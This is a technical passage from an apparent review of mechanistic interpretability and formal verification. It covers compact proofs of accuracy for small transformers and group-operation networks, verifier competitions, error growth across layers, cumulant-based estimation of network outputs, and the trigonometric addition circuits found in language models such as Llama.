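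The weights reduce exactly to three tables with 64 rows and 64 columns, plus two small tables for the effects of position. The large tables contain:

- the attention score that each possible last number gives to every other number
- the amount that each attended number adds to every logit
- the amount that the last number adds to the logits directly, bypassing the attention head

The "cubic" proof uses this split. The head's output is a weighted average because the attention shares add up to 1. For a given largest number and last number, the worst case therefore has copies of one other number in all the remaining places. The researchers prove that if the network answers all these simplified sequences correctly, it also answers every mixture of them correctly. The program needs to check fewer than 64³ = 262,144 combinations of three numbers, each in a few variants. The bound is below the true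 accuracy partly because a failure on one simplified sequence counts against every real sequence containing the same three numbers, even those with fewer copies of the harmful number.

Besides brute force and the cubic proof, there are 100 "sub-cubic" strategies, which avoid going through all the combinations of three by relying on more of the mechanism. Attention hardly depends on the last number and rises steadily with size, so the program can group together all numbers well below the largest and assume the worst case for the group. If another number is too close to the largest, the program counts the sequence as an error. This noticeably lowers the accuracy it can prove, since 6.1% of all sequences contain a number exactly one below the largest.

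| Proof | Accuracy proved | Operations | Numbers left unexplained |
|---|---|---|---|
| Brute force | 99.92% | 2⁴⁷ | 2³⁰ |
| Cubic | 95.3% | 2²⁵ | 2¹⁴ |
| Sub-cubic | 70.2% | 2²¹ | 2¹³ |
| Sub-cubic, simplified attention table | 67.5% | 2²² | 2¹² |
| Sub-cubic, without the "mean+diff" trick | 34.9% | 2²¹ | 2¹³ |

The cubic proof takes about four million times fewer operations than brute force, and the accuracy it proves is less than five percentage points lower. The last column measures how much of the network a proof treats as a black box. Brute force treats the whole network as a list of 64 logits for each of the 16.8 million sequences, or about a billion numbers. The five tables in the cubic proof have 12,800 entries in total.

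The reduction in computation grows quickly with sequence length. For a model that finds the largest of 20 numbers, brute force would take about 2¹⁴⁸ operations, which the researchers estimate is 2⁷⁰ times the computation used to train GPT-3. The cubic proof took less than two minutes and proved an average accuracy of 88.4%.

Across all the strategies, proofs that used more of the mechanism were shorter but generally gave weaker accuracy bounds. Among proofs that assume the attention table follows a single pattern, however, the bound was tighter in networks where this assumption was closer to the truth. For the strategy with the clearest trend, this closeness explained 41% of the variation in the bound. The study therefore supports a link between faithful explanations and tight bounds, but only among similar proofs.

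### The mean+diff trick

The sub-cubic proofs lose accuracy partly by combining worst cases that cannot occur together. Suppose the correct answer's lead over a wrong one is f(x, y) + g(y, z), where y is the largest number in the sequence and x and z are two others. Minimising f and g separately avoids searching over all three variables, but the two minima may occur at different values of y. The table gives a made-up example with two possible values of y.

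| y | Smallest f | Values of g as z varies | Average of g |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | −4 | 6 or 7 | 6.5 |
| 2 | 6 | −4 or 0 | −2 |

The true smallest lead is 2 for either value of y, so the network is always right. Adding the separate minima gives a lower bound of −4 + (−4) = −8, which is too low to prove this.

The mean+diff trick moves the average of g into the first part. The sums are then −4 + 6.5 = 2.5 for y = 1 and 6 − 2 = 4 for y = 2, so the minimum is 2.5. The second part contains only the deviations of g from its average, and the lowest is −2. The total is 2.5 − 2 = 0.5, which is below the true lead of 2 but still positive, so the answer is provably correct.

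The trick works well when g depends mainly on y and only slightly on z, and the analyst knows from the mechanism where this holds. In the transformers, it raised the average bound from 34.9% to 70.2% with almost no extra computation.

### Networks that learn group operations

Modular addition is a group operation, a rule for combining any two elements of a set so that each combination can be undone. Another group operation is carrying out two rearrangements of five objects in succession, where the order matters. There are 120 rearrangements and 14,400 ordered pairs of them. In *Towards a unified and verified understanding of group-operation networks*, Wu, Jaburi and colleagues trained 100 networks with one hidden ReLU layer on this task to try to settle the conflict between the explanations of Chughtai et al. and Stander et al.

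Chughtai et al. proposed that the network represents each rearrangement as a matrix, multiplies two of these matrices to get the matrix of the combined rearrangement, and compares the result with each possible answer. They identified the matrices correctly but didn't explain how ReLU neurons multiply them.

Stander et al. instead linked each neuron to a set of possible answers, such as all the rearrangements that send object 2 to position 5. The neuron's two inputs cancel when the correct answer is in that set, so an active neuron is evidence for answers outside the set. This explanation omits the network's bias terms and the size of the inputs when they don't cancel.

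Wu and colleagues found that both sets of observations were true of individual neurons, but neither explained how the neurons work together. In a typical case, the matrices permute five evenly spaced vectors in four dimensions. Each neuron corresponds to an ordered pair of these vectors, so a complete circuit needs at least 25 neurons. Changing the inputs only reshuffles the pairs, much as changing a + b only shifts the starting point of the integral in a modular addition network. The idealised circuit therefore has the same margin for all 14,400 inputs, and a single run is enough to check that margin.

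Their program turns this explanation into a bound in four steps:

1. Build an idealised network that follows the explanation exactly.
2. Find its margin.
3. For each input, bound how far the real network's logits can differ from the idealised ones.
4. Count the inputs for which the margin is larger than this difference.

This is close to the four-premise argument, except that the idealised circuit replaces the numerical scheme and the difference in logits is the residual. The program took 0.75 seconds on average, compared with 2.20 seconds for brute force. In theory, the advantage grows in proportion to the number of elements in the group.

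Roughly half the networks had bounds near 100%, and most of the rest had a bound of zero. The bound was at least 95% for 45% of the networks, and the average was 50.4%. A program based on the sets of answers alone gave a vacuous bound for every network, because the possible difference in logits was much larger than the margin. The researchers did not report a separate bound for the matrix explanation, but wrote that they could not obtain useful bounds from the earlier explanations alone.

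Because of these failures, the researchers looked more closely at the networks with low bounds, and found that the new explanation was wrong in some way for 45% of all the networks. Some circuits lacked neurons for certain pairs of vectors, and in others a quantity varied between pairs when it should have been constant. The bound averaged 91.7% for the remaining 55% of networks. The researchers speculate that the circuits with missing pairs approximate the full sum by numerical integration, as the modular addition networks do, but they did not test this.

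### What a loose bound means

A low bound can result from a poor proof as well as a poor explanation. For example, the mean+diff trick doubled the bound without changing the network or the basic account of how it works. Wu and colleagues say their vacuous results may likewise reflect needlessly pessimistic assumptions in the program for the sets of answers. Turning an informal explanation into a program involves choices, and someone else might find a better translation.

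A high bound is much stronger evidence. The program's bound is valid for any weights, so it cannot come from wishful interpretation, and a program that uses little compute can reach a high bound only if the network has structure that the program exploits. Even then, other explanations might justify the same calculation.

The usual alternative is to intervene on parts of the network and see whether its behaviour changes as predicted. Stander et al. supported their explanation this way. Wu and colleagues repeated the interventions on a network to which that explanation could not apply, and the results were qualitatively similar. The success of the interventions was therefore only weak evidence for the explanation, although their failure could have counted against it.

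Ayonrinde and Jaburi compared four interpretability methods against standards for good explanations from the philosophy of science, and judged compact proofs promising because they account for many of those standards. Jaburi also worked on the group-operation study. Comparing several proofs of the same explanation would be most useful. If skilled attempts at a proof all fail at the same step, the explanation probably has a gap there.

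### Verifiers that need no mechanism

A generic verifier takes a network, a range of inputs and a condition on the outputs, then automatically tries to prove that the condition holds for every input in the range or to find a counterexample. The best verifiers calculate upper and lower bounds on each neuron's value, layer by layer, and split the problem into cases when the bounds are too loose.

The two-neuron network ReLU(x) + ReLU(−x) shows why splitting the input into cases helps. If x lies between −1 and 1, each neuron's output lies between 0 and 1, so adding the two ranges bounds the sum between 0 and 2. The true maximum is 1, because the neurons are never active together, and treating negative and positive x separately gives this exact bound. But each neuron that could be either on or off may double the number of cases, so 30 such neurons could produce about a billion.

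Ladner, Kaulen and colleagues (2026), in *The 7th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2026)*, describe what current tools attempt. The test problems include:

- an aircraft collision-avoidance system with 300 neurons and five inputs
- image transformers with two or three layers
- an image classifier with 138 million parameters, for which the tools check changes to anything from a single pixel to the whole image

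In most of the image problems, the task is to determine whether the prediction stays the same when every pixel changes slightly. This is hard even for fairly small networks. One group of test problems comes from six image classifiers trained to be easier to verify. One of these classified 83.5% of ordinary test images correctly, but the leading verifier could prove only 66.0% of its predictions both correct and stable when each pixel changed by up to 2 parts in 255. Across all six networks, 5% of 60,000 checks were unfinished after 1,000 seconds.

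Generic verifiers can also help to find mechanisms. *Formal Mechanistic Interpretability* (Hadad, Katz and Bassan, 2026) uses the leading verifier to search image networks for circuits, meaning small sets of components that reproduce the full network's output. The method tries removing one component at a time and leaves it out only if the verifier proves that the circuit's logits stay within a set distance of the full network's for every input in a small neighbourhood. Circuits chosen by testing sample inputs met this standard in only 9.5% to 46.5% of cases, depending on the dataset. The proved circuits met it by construction and were only slightly larger, but they took 3 to 50 minutes to find on average, compared with less than a second for sampling.

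The same approach works on single layers of language models. Researchers often interpret such a layer through a simpler substitute network with more readable neurons. *The Misery of Mechanistic Interpretability* (Ladner and Althoff, 2026) bounds the largest gap between a layer and its substitute over a region that covers rewordings of a given sentence. In the terms of premise 1, this residual is proved rather than measured. The gaps were substantial in every layer of GPT-2, an early language model, and grew in later layers. Retraining one substitute using the verifier's bounds reduced its proved gap by about 90%. The guarantees apply only near the chosen sentences, and the verifiers cannot yet handle the full model.

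### Local and global guarantees

Knowing a model's mechanism makes it possible to prove claims about the entire input space. The proof for the model that finds the largest of 20 numbers covers all 64²⁰ (about 10³⁶) possible sequences, including sequences unlike any in the training data. By contrast, showing that an image classifier is stable around 1,000 photographs doesn't establish how it treats other photographs.

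The difference is partly one of scale. Generic verifiers can cover an entire input space when it has few dimensions. In one set of problems from the 2026 competition, a safety property of controllers for physical systems must hold in every state within fixed limits, and these systems have only two to six state variables. Both compact-proof studies compared their methods with brute force, not with a generic verifier, so it is unclear how much of the reduction in computation depends on a human explanation. The operation counts also leave out the human effort of finding the mechanism and writing the proof.

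Like the interpolation bounds, a global accuracy bound requires a known right answer for every input, which a proof of local stability doesn't. If a proof covers 95.3% of sequences, someone who chooses the inputs can pick from the other 4.7%, where the network may be wrong, so the bound is not a worst-case guarantee. Because the program checks groups of inputs separately, an analyst can list the sequences for which it proves the network's answer correct and rely on the network only for those. Weighting the groups differently extends the proof to other input distributions, but the bound could be much lower if difficult sequences become common.

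### Real numbers and computer arithmetic

The arguments in these proofs concern real numbers, but rounding error affects both the program that calculates the bound and the network itself. Gross and colleagues explain that a complete proof would also need a limit on the rounding error in the calculated bound and another on the difference between the network's accuracy in exact arithmetic and its accuracy on a real computer. Subtracting both limits from the bound would make it rigorous. They left this to future work and expect existing methods to be sufficient.

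For small networks, the correction for rounding should be minor. A standard worst-case bound for a sum of n products is n times the rounding error of one operation. In 32-bit arithmetic, a sum over 512 neurons could then be wrong by about 0.003% of the combined size of its terms, far less than the margins calculated for modular addition. With 16-bit numbers throughout, the bound rises to 25%. Real hardware often adds up 16-bit products in 32-bit arithmetic, which avoids most of this error, but a proof would have to specify the hardware's behaviour, including the order of the additions, which can change the result.

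Rounding has caused problems for generic verifiers. Earlier editions of the competition accepted counterexamples that broke the conditions by a tiny amount. Ladner and colleagues explain that one tool could then prove a property while another "disproved" it, and both answers could count as correct under the rules. In 2026, a counterexample had to meet the conditions exactly before it could overrule another tool's proof. The organisers also specified the software that runs the network, but its outputs are rounded too, so borderline cases can still depend on how a particular computer does the calculation.

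Verifiers can also contain ordinary programming errors. Eight of the 13 tools in the competition gave at least one answer that the organisers classed as incorrect or lacking a valid counterexample. The winner had one such answer and the fourth-placed tool had 94. In the longer term, the organisers aim to require proofs that a separate program can check. Compact proofs could meet the same standard, since the general argument and a record of the program's calculations together form a complete proof once they account for rounding.

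## How errors combine across layers

The networks with proved bounds on their quadrature or on the largest-of-four task have only one layer, while large language models have dozens. In a deep network, every layer after the first receives activations that already differ from what the explanation predicts, and it may increase the difference. A proof has to cover the worst case at each layer, so its bound can become useless after a few layers even if the real error stays small. The main alternative is to estimate how errors typically combine, which gives up the guarantee.

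### The error recursion

Suppose an explanation predicts a network's activations after every layer, and let eₗ be the distance between the real and predicted activations after layer l. This error has two sources. The real activations entering the layer differ from the predicted ones by eₗ₋₁, and a layer with Lipschitz constant K can stretch that difference to at most K·eₗ₋₁. The explanation also describes the layer itself imperfectly. Even if the layer received exactly the predicted activations, its output would differ from the next prediction by some amount, at most δ. Adding the two gives

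eₗ ≤ K·eₗ₋₁ + δ

If the input has no error, the bound after L layers is δ·(1 + K + K² + … + K^(L−1)). The table shows this bound when every layer adds a new error of 0.01.

| Stretch factor K | Bound after 12 layers | Bound after 48 layers |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 0.02 | 0.02 |
| 1 | 0.12 | 0.48 |
| 1.1 | 0.21 | 9.6 |
| 2 | 41 | 2.8 trillion |

When K is below 1, each layer shrinks the errors from earlier layers, so depth does no harm. Newton's iteration does this near the solution. When K is 2, the error from the first layer alone grows to about 20 by the twelfth layer.

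These figures assume that the errors all point in the same direction. If they are independent and K is 1, they partly cancel, and the typical total after 12 layers is 0.01 × √12, or about 0.035, instead of 0.12. If every layer really doubles every difference, independence helps much less, and the typical total is still about 24.

### Stability in numerical analysis

Numerical analysts face the same problem with schemes that move forward in time. They call a scheme stable if it doesn't amplify small errors without limit. A scheme can be very accurate at each step and still be unstable. One textbook example is the rule

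next value = −4 × current value + 5 × previous value + Δt × (4 × current rate + 2 × previous rate)

This rule is exact for cubic polynomials, so its error in a single step is tiny for any smooth function. For a quantity that always equals 1, the rates are zero and the rule correctly gives −4 + 5 = 1. But if rounding changes the second value to 1.0000001, each further step multiplies the error by about −5, and eleven steps later the computed value is about −3.

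Peter Lax proved that, for a broad class of linear equations, a scheme whose local errors vanish as the steps shrink converges to the true solution if and only if it is stable. A trained network has a fixed number of layers and no step size to shrink, so an analyst can't rely on a limit and has to calculate the actual stretch factors.

The residual stream could in principle keep these factors small. If what a layer adds to the stream has Lipschitz constant c, the layer's stretch factor is at most 1 + c. With 12 layers and c = 1/12, the bound in the example above is 0.19. A stable time-stepping scheme works similarly, since halving the step size doubles the number of steps but also halves c.

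Ordinary training doesn't seem to produce such small constants. *Training Transformers with Enforced Lipschitz Bounds* (2025) describes transformers whose Lipschitz constant has a proven upper bound throughout training. A model with 145 million parameters and a constant below 10 reached 21% accuracy on internet text. Matching a standard model's 39.4% accuracy raised the upper bound to 10²⁶⁴, equivalent to doubling a difference 877 times.

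The real stretch is probably far smaller than the product of the layers' constants. The two are equal only if each layer stretches most in the direction that the previous one stretched most. If one layer doubles the first coordinate and halves the second, and the next layer does the reverse, the product is 4, although together they change nothing. Proving this requires examining the two layers together, which takes more computation than examining each separately.

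### Structureless errors

The same difficulty can arise within a single attention head. In the largest-of-four networks, the table of attention scores is the product of four matrices. The table is close to rank one, so its rows are nearly multiples of a single pattern, in which scores rise with the size of the number. A shorter proof can avoid multiplying the matrices by splitting each one into a rank-one part and a small remainder, then bounding the combined effect of the remainders. *Compact Proofs of Model Performance via Mechanistic Interpretability* reports that this made the proved error bound orders of magnitude larger than the actual error, and the resulting bound on accuracy was trivial.

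This happens in the paper's main model. To get the tightest bounds, the researchers first removed one or two rank-one parts from each matrix. The product of the remaining parts changed the difference between two scores for the same last number by less than 1.85. Before the network's usual rescaling, scores rise by about 7 from one number to the next, so the actual change is too small to affect which number gets the most attention. The table shows the bounds that different methods could prove on this change, and the last column divides each bound by 7.

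| Method | Largest difference | In steps between neighbouring numbers |
|---|---|---|
| Direct calculation | 1.85 | 0.3 |
| Multiply the remainders, then find the product's largest stretch | 10.7 | 1.5 |
| Find each remainder's largest stretch, then multiply these | 43 | 6 |
| Follow the largest possible differences through the chain | 97 | 14 |
| Multiply the overall sizes of the remainders (root of the summed squares) | 2,732 | 390 |

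The inputs range only from 0 to 63, so a possible error of 390 steps would allow the network to attend most to the smallest number. Even the bound of 97 lowers the accuracy that can be proved. The program proved an average accuracy of 31.6% across all 151 networks when it followed differences through the chain in this way, compared with 67.5% when it could multiply some of the matrices first.

Gross and colleagues call these errors structureless because the remainders look like random noise, with entries that roughly follow a normal distribution. When they replaced the entries with random numbers of the same size, the largest difference in the product was about 1.3. The difference with the real entries is somewhat larger, so a little structure may remain. The researchers suspect that training tolerates larger errors for large numbers, where the two largest inputs are more often far apart.

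Random numbers mostly cancel when added, but a worst-case bound has to hold even when they don't. Multiplying four matrices of this kind involves three successive sums over 32 terms. If the signs are random, a sum of 32 similar terms is typically √32, or about 5.7, times the size of one term, but in the worst case it is 32 times the size of one term. The bound therefore exceeds the typical value by a factor of about 5.7 for each sum, or roughly 180 over all three.

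An analyst can prove that the errors cancel by carrying out the multiplication, but the proof was meant to avoid that computation. Gross and colleagues speculate that there is often no short explanation for why such errors don't build up across layers. If so, even a complete account of a network's mechanism would leave some error that is harmless in practice but takes a lot of computation to bound. Learned quadrature is easier to handle because only a few waves matter, and an analyst can check with little computation whether each one cancels.

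### A recursion for small language models

Researchers wrote the existing compact proofs by hand for each task, which would be impractical for language models. *Interactions between crosscoder features* (2026) proposes generating such proofs from a crosscoder, a separate network that describes a model's activations in many layers with a single list of features. In the main experiments, about 20 of 1,536 features are active for each token. Each layer has its own matrix, which turns the strengths of these features into predicted activations. Many features have a recognisable meaning, such as the verb "loved" or the comma after "One day".

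Because one list predicts the activations in every layer, the recursion applies directly. The paper splits each layer's new error into two parts. One is the difference between the layer's response to all the features together and the sum of its responses to each feature separately. The other is the difference between that sum and the crosscoder's prediction for the next layer.

The first part comes from interactions between features. Suppose two features contribute 3 and −2 to the input of a ReLU neuron. Together they produce ReLU(1) = 1, but their separate outputs, 3 and 0, add up to 3. The proof simplifies this by keeping only the feature with the largest contribution, called the dominant feature. ReLU has Lipschitz constant 1, so leaving out the other features changes the neuron's output by at most the size of their contributions, which is 2 in this example. The strength of the interaction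 between feature j and the dominant feature at a neuron is therefore

(size of the neuron's output weights) × |contribution of j to the neuron's input| / N

where N is the typical size of the activations in that layer, so that layers are comparable. This measure takes an amount of computation proportional to the number of features. A standard alternative, the Shapley–Taylor index, takes exponentially more, but gave qualitatively similar results when the researchers used it to decide which features to delete.

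The main model, TinyStories-Instruct-33M, has four layers and writes simple children's stories. In ordinary crosscoders, the dominant feature supplied on average only 30% of the total contribution to a neuron, leaving 70% for the error bound. The researchers then trained crosscoders with a penalty on interactions:

- The dominant share rose to 60% with almost no loss of accuracy in reconstructing the activations.
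- It reached 80% with a reconstruction error 20% larger, and 92% with an error 25% larger.
- With a moderate penalty, keeping only the dominant feature at each neuron in the second layer preserved 63% of the performance of the full reconstruction, compared with 10% for ordinary crosscoders.

The trade-off between concentration and accuracy was similar in other language models with 14 million to 1 billion parameters.

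Even with these improvements, the errors are too large to give a non-vacuous bound for the full network, although the bounds within a single MLP layer are non-vacuous. The researchers have worked out the interaction measure only for MLP layers. They have a partial analysis of attention, where few pairs of features seem to interact strongly, and have not yet analysed layer normalisation, which rescales the activations.

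Pessimistic assumptions are only part of the problem. When the researchers replaced real activations with reconstructed ones, the share of performance they recovered fell from over 90% in the first layer to 13% in the last. A tighter proof wouldn't remove this drop, because it was measured. Even a successful proof of this kind would bound the model's loss only on a chosen set of texts, whereas the largest-of-four proofs cover every possible input.

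The same method works poorly on modular addition. In a one-layer transformer trained on this task, the reconstruction broke down once the dominant feature's share passed 60%. Each neuron there needs both a cosine and a sine, so a single feature is not enough. The quadrature account avoids this problem by treating a group of about a hundred neurons as one sum.

### Estimating typical behaviour

Gross and colleagues suggest replacing worst-case assumptions with estimates for the typical case. The Alignment Research Center (ARC), a nonprofit that funded their study, has developed such a method. *Estimating the expected output of wide random MLPs more efficiently than sampling* (Wu, Lecomte and colleagues, 2026) presents it for networks with random weights and several hidden layers of n neurons each. Given the weights of one such network, the method estimates its average output over normally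 distributed inputs.

The exact answer is an integral over n variables, so estimating it is also numerical integration, but here the analyst does it instead of the network. The usual approach is Monte Carlo sampling, which runs the network on many random inputs and averages the outputs. ARC's method, cumulant propagation, tracks the distribution of the activations from layer to layer without running the network.

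Cumulants are numbers that describe the shape of a distribution. First-order cumulants are the means, and second-order ones are the variances and covariances. Higher ones measure departures from a normal distribution, for which they are all zero. The analyst chooses the highest order K to track. With K = 2, the method works as follows:

1. Start with the inputs, which have mean 0, variance 1 and no covariance.
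2. Multiply by the layer's weight matrix W. Means μ become Wμ, and the covariance matrix Σ becomes WΣWᵀ. This step introduces no new error.
3. Treat each neuron's input as normally distributed, and calculate the mean and variance of its output from a formula. If the input has mean 0 and variance 1, the ReLU output has mean 0.399 and variance 0.341.
4. Update the covariance between each pair of neurons, using an approximation of ReLU.
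5. Repeat steps 2 to 4 for every hidden layer, then apply the last matrix and read off the means.

The approximation in step 4 comes from a Hermite expansion, which writes a function as a sum of polynomials suited to normally distributed inputs, much as a Fourier series writes it as a sum of waves. For an input z with mean 0 and variance 1,

ReLU(z) = 0.399 + 0.5·z + 0.199·(z² − 1) + …

The method keeps only the 0.5·z term when it updates covariances. Two inputs with covariance 0.1 then produce outputs with covariance 0.5 × 0.5 × 0.1 = 0.025, close to the exact value of 0.0258.

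This shortcut works because the covariance between two different neurons is typically small, about 1/√n. It would fail for a neuron's own variance, giving 0.25 instead of 0.341 however wide the network is. Step 3 therefore calculates variances separately. Without this correction and a related one, the error no longer shrank as the networks got wider.

The method is exact with one hidden layer because the inputs are normally distributed. In later layers, each neuron receives a weighted sum of many ReLU outputs, which is close to normal if the layer is wide. The mean squared error therefore falls as 1/nᴷ, where n is the width. With K = 3, doubling the width divides the error by about eight.

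### Accuracy compared with sampling

Wu, Lecomte and colleagues prove that, for a fixed number of layers, the best version of their method reaches a mean squared error of order ε² in time proportional to n/ε², where n is the width. Sampling takes time proportional to n²/ε², which is longer by a factor of n. The theorem requires ε² to be at most about 1/n² and covers only polynomial activation functions, though the researchers expect it to extend to others.

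The researchers tested ReLU networks with a width of 256. With two hidden layers, the method needed around 1,000 times less arithmetic than sampling for the same accuracy. With four, it typically needed 10 to 100 times less, and in some cases over 100 times less. With eight, it did worse than sampling once K reached 4. Quasi-Monte Carlo sampling, which spreads the sample points more evenly, improved on ordinary sampling by a factor of at most about 10. All these comparisons count arithmetic operations. *Mechanistic estimation for wide random MLPs*, ARC's summary of the work, notes that the method often takes longer than sampling in practice because the researchers haven't optimised the software.

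The advantage is greater for rare events. The researchers replaced the last ReLU with a function that outputs 1 above a threshold and 0 otherwise, so the average output became a probability. With the computation needed for 5,695 samples, sampling is of little use for estimating probabilities much below 1 in 5,695. The new method kept its relative error under 30% for probabilities 100 times smaller. This matters because ARC aims to estimate how often a model would behave catastrophically, even if it never does so in testing.

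### The missing guarantee

These estimates don't satisfy the four-premise argument, because they don't limit the error of any particular network. The theorem concerns the squared error averaged over random choices of the weights. If the root mean square error is 0.001, for instance, at most 1% of random networks can have an error above 0.01, but the theorem doesn't identify them. The estimates also average over inputs, so they don't show that a network is accurate on every input.

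The accuracy of the estimates depends on their assumptions about independence. A researcher at ARC illustrates this with the whole numbers up to 2³⁰, about a billion, each of which has either an even or an odd number of prime factors. Suppose one checks 1,000 of them and finds 520 even cases and 480 odd. Sampling would estimate a 4% surplus of even cases overall. ARC's approach starts by assuming that the two cases are equally common and unrelated between numbers, so it estimates a surplus of only 40 among the full billion. If that assumption were false, the estimate could be very wrong. ARC hopes that every such failure has a structural cause, which an analyst could find and add to the estimate.

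Trained networks are the most important open problem, because training creates relations between weights that chance would almost never produce, such as the doubled phases in modular addition networks. According to ARC, specific higher-order departures from a normal distribution can become much more important after training, and the estimator would need advice about which ones to track. One idea is to record structure as training creates it and treat the rest of the weights as random. A learned numerical scheme might supply part of that structure. But an ARC researcher writes that the group doesn't yet fully understand any non-trivial example of adding structure in this way.

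Depth is also a problem for random networks. Wu, Lecomte and colleagues conjecture that the mean squared error grows no faster than (L/n)ᴷ for L hidden layers, and their measurements roughly agree. With K = 3, going from 4 layers to 32 would multiply the error by up to about 500, whereas sampling error doesn't grow with depth. In 2026 ARC launched a public contest, with at least $100,000 in prizes, to find better estimators. jamesrahenry describes the contest's networks as 32 layers deep and 256 neurons wide.

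The method also needs a formula for the input distribution, and none exists for real data such as the questions people ask a chatbot. The ARC researcher suggests fitting a distribution to samples of real inputs, then calculating the model's average behaviour on that distribution from its weights. In simple cases this needs fewer samples than estimating the average by running the model on each one, but the result also depends on how well the fitted distribution represents unusual inputs.

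## Evidence from large language models and the prospects for scale

Language models represent numbers using sine and cosine waves, much as modular addition networks do, and researchers have found a small group of neurons that one model uses to add numbers. Nobody has yet derived the sum from these neurons' weights or bounded its error. Other researchers argue that language models do arithmetic with a collection of separate rules, which would make the error harder to bound. Outside arithmetic, most behaviours that people want guarantees about have no mathematical definition against which to measure a model's error.

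### Numbers on several circles

In 2024 Tianyi Zhou and colleagues reported that a version of GPT-2 fine-tuned on addition relies on Fourier components in its representation of numbers. Kantamneni and Tegmark (2025), in *Language Models Use Trigonometry to Do Addition*, looked for the same structure in three general-purpose models: GPT-J, Pythia-6.9B and Llama 3.1 8B. They fitted the internal vector for a number a with nine functions: a itself, and the cosine and sine of 2πa/T for T = 2, 5, 10 and 100. Each cosine and sine pair places the number on a circle that repeats every T numbers. For example, 17 is at position 1 on the circle of period 2, and at positions 2, 7 and 17 on the circles of period 5, 10 and 100. The term a stretches the circles into a helix.

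Researchers tested whether GPT-J uses this structure by giving it a sum with the wrong first number, then replacing that number's internal vector with the fitted vector for the right one. At the best layer, this raised the correct answer's logit 86% as much as inserting the real vector did. A polynomial fit with the same number of terms raised it 37% as much.

Kantamneni and Tegmark conclude that the models use the clock method. In GPT-J, attention heads copy the two helices to the final position, MLP layers 14 to 18 build the helix for a + b, and later layers turn it into an answer. The helix for a + b had less influence on the answer in Llama than in the other two models.

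### The addition module in Llama

*Arithmetic in the Wild* (Feucht, Haklay and colleagues, 2026), a study from the interpretability company Goodfire, examined Llama more closely by tracing questions such as "what month is six months after August?" through the model. Llama places the months on a circle of their own, but it answers by computing 8 + 6 = 14 and converting 14 to February in later layers, rather than by moving six steps around that circle.

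The researchers found a small part of the residual stream that holds the result after layer 18, and copied its contents from one prompt to another. Copying from "6 + 8 =" into a question about months tended to produce February. Copying from "six months after August" into an ordinary sum tended to produce 14 or, surprisingly, 114. Across all the questions about months, the model produced the predicted sum, or that sum plus 100, more than 60% of the time. This is good evidence of a shared mechanism, because they had located the relevant part of the stream separately for each task.

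About 0.2% of the neurons in the layer's MLP, 28 in total, perform most of this computation. Setting them to zero cut accuracy on sums of numbers up to 100 from 95% to 24%. Keeping them and zeroing the layer's other neurons left accuracy at 86%. The 28 neurons fall into six groups, each of which writes to a circle with a different period: 2, 5, 10, 20, 50 or 100.

The table shows why several circles help, assuming that later layers score each candidate answer by adding one wave per circle, with all waves equally strong. The figures come from direct calculation and cover answers less than 100 apart. Llama may weight the waves differently.

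| Periods | Score of correct answer | Best wrong score | Error of that answer | Margin |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 1 | 0.998 | 1 | 0.002 |
| 2, 5, 10, 100 | 4 | 3.809 | 10 | 0.191 |
| 5, 10, 20, 50, 100 | 5 | 4.059 | 1 | 0.941 |
| 2, 5, 10, 20, 50, 100 | 6 | 3.5 | 20 or 40 | 2.5 |

Without the circle of period 2, the closest competitors are the answers one too high and one too low. When Feucht and colleagues zeroed the two neurons of period 2, probability likewise moved to neighbouring answers. The table also suggests where 114 comes from. All six periods divide 100, so 14 and 114 have the same position on every circle, and distinguishing them requires other information.

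The causal evidence has a significant gap. When the researchers moved the positions on the circles to those for a different sum, the model's answers changed to match on average, but only when the researchers also enlarged the circles to ten times their natural size. Results were uneven across individual prompts, and the intervention largely failed on "three months after January". Goodfire's summary of the work, *A Geometric Calculator Inside a Neural Network*, therefore calls the account "compelling, but incomplete". If circles of natural size don't determine the answer, something else contributes to it, and a proof would have to count that contribution as residual.

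The readings of the circles are also too noisy for a worst-case bound. *Algorithms in a real LLM*, on an individual's website, reports reproducing Goodfire's six circles with separate code, with an R² above 0.93 for each. At 0.93, the typical error is about 19% of a circle's radius. The margin of 2.5 in the table tolerates errors of up to 21% on every circle at once, so the largest errors probably exceed that limit. Some of this noise may come from the method used to read the circles rather than from the model.

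### How the neurons form the sum

Kantamneni and Tegmark write that they don't know how the MLP layers build the new helix. They suspect the layers use trigonometric identities but could not isolate the calculation, and they mention the numerical integration found by Yip and colleagues as one of many possibilities.

Feucht and colleagues make more progress. Llama's MLP layers are gated, so each neuron computes two weighted sums of its inputs, passes one through SiLU, a smooth relative of ReLU, and multiplies the results. In questions about hours, 17 of the 28 neurons receive one of the two numbers mainly through the first sum and the other mainly through the second. Each neuron's output is an arrow on its circle, and in the examples shown the arrows add up to one that points close to the right answer. The researchers suggest that this arrangement helps the layer multiply, but they don't derive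 the total from the weights or bound its error. In ordinary addition problems, all 28 neurons mix the two numbers in both weighted sums.

Gating could change which error theorem applies. The clock method has to multiply cosines and sines, which ReLU neurons can only approximate. *Provable Benefits of Sinusoidal Activation for Modular Addition* (2025) constructs such an approximation by hand, using linear interpolation of z² on seven equal pieces between −1 and 1. By the usual bound, the interpolation error is at most 1/49. The construction computes products from differences of squares, so the cosine of the summed angle is off by at most 2/49 and the sine by at most 4/49.

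A gated layer doesn't need this approximation. SiLU(x) is x/(1 + e^(−x)), and SiLU(x) − SiLU(−x) is exactly x. Two gated neurons with opposite signs therefore give an exact product:

SiLU(x)·y + SiLU(−x)·(−y) = xy

Three such products with evenly spaced phases are enough to place a + b exactly on a circle. This takes six neurons, which happens to be the size of Llama's group for period 5. The construction shows only what the architecture allows, and nobody has reported testing whether Llama's neurons form such pairs. If they do, the scheme has no truncation error, so theorems from numerical analysis would be of little use and the only difficulty would be the residual. If the neurons instead act as quadrature nodes, Llama has very few of them, averaging under five per circle compared with the hundred or so in the modular addition network.

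### Counting characters for line breaks

Approximation is easier to see in *When Models Manipulate Manifolds* (Gurnee, Ameisen and colleagues, 2025), which studies how Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Haiku predicts line breaks in text with a fixed line width. The model receives tokens rather than characters, so it has to compute how many characters the current line contains, how many are left, and whether the next word fits.

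The exact character count is the total length of the tokens since the last line break, and the model estimates it with several attention heads. Each head roughly multiplies the number of tokens by their average length, about four characters, and corrects for tokens that are longer or shorter than average. Different heads cover different parts of the line, and heads in the next layer refine the estimate. Five heads in the first layer predict the count with an R² of 0.93, and eleven heads across two layers reach 0.97.

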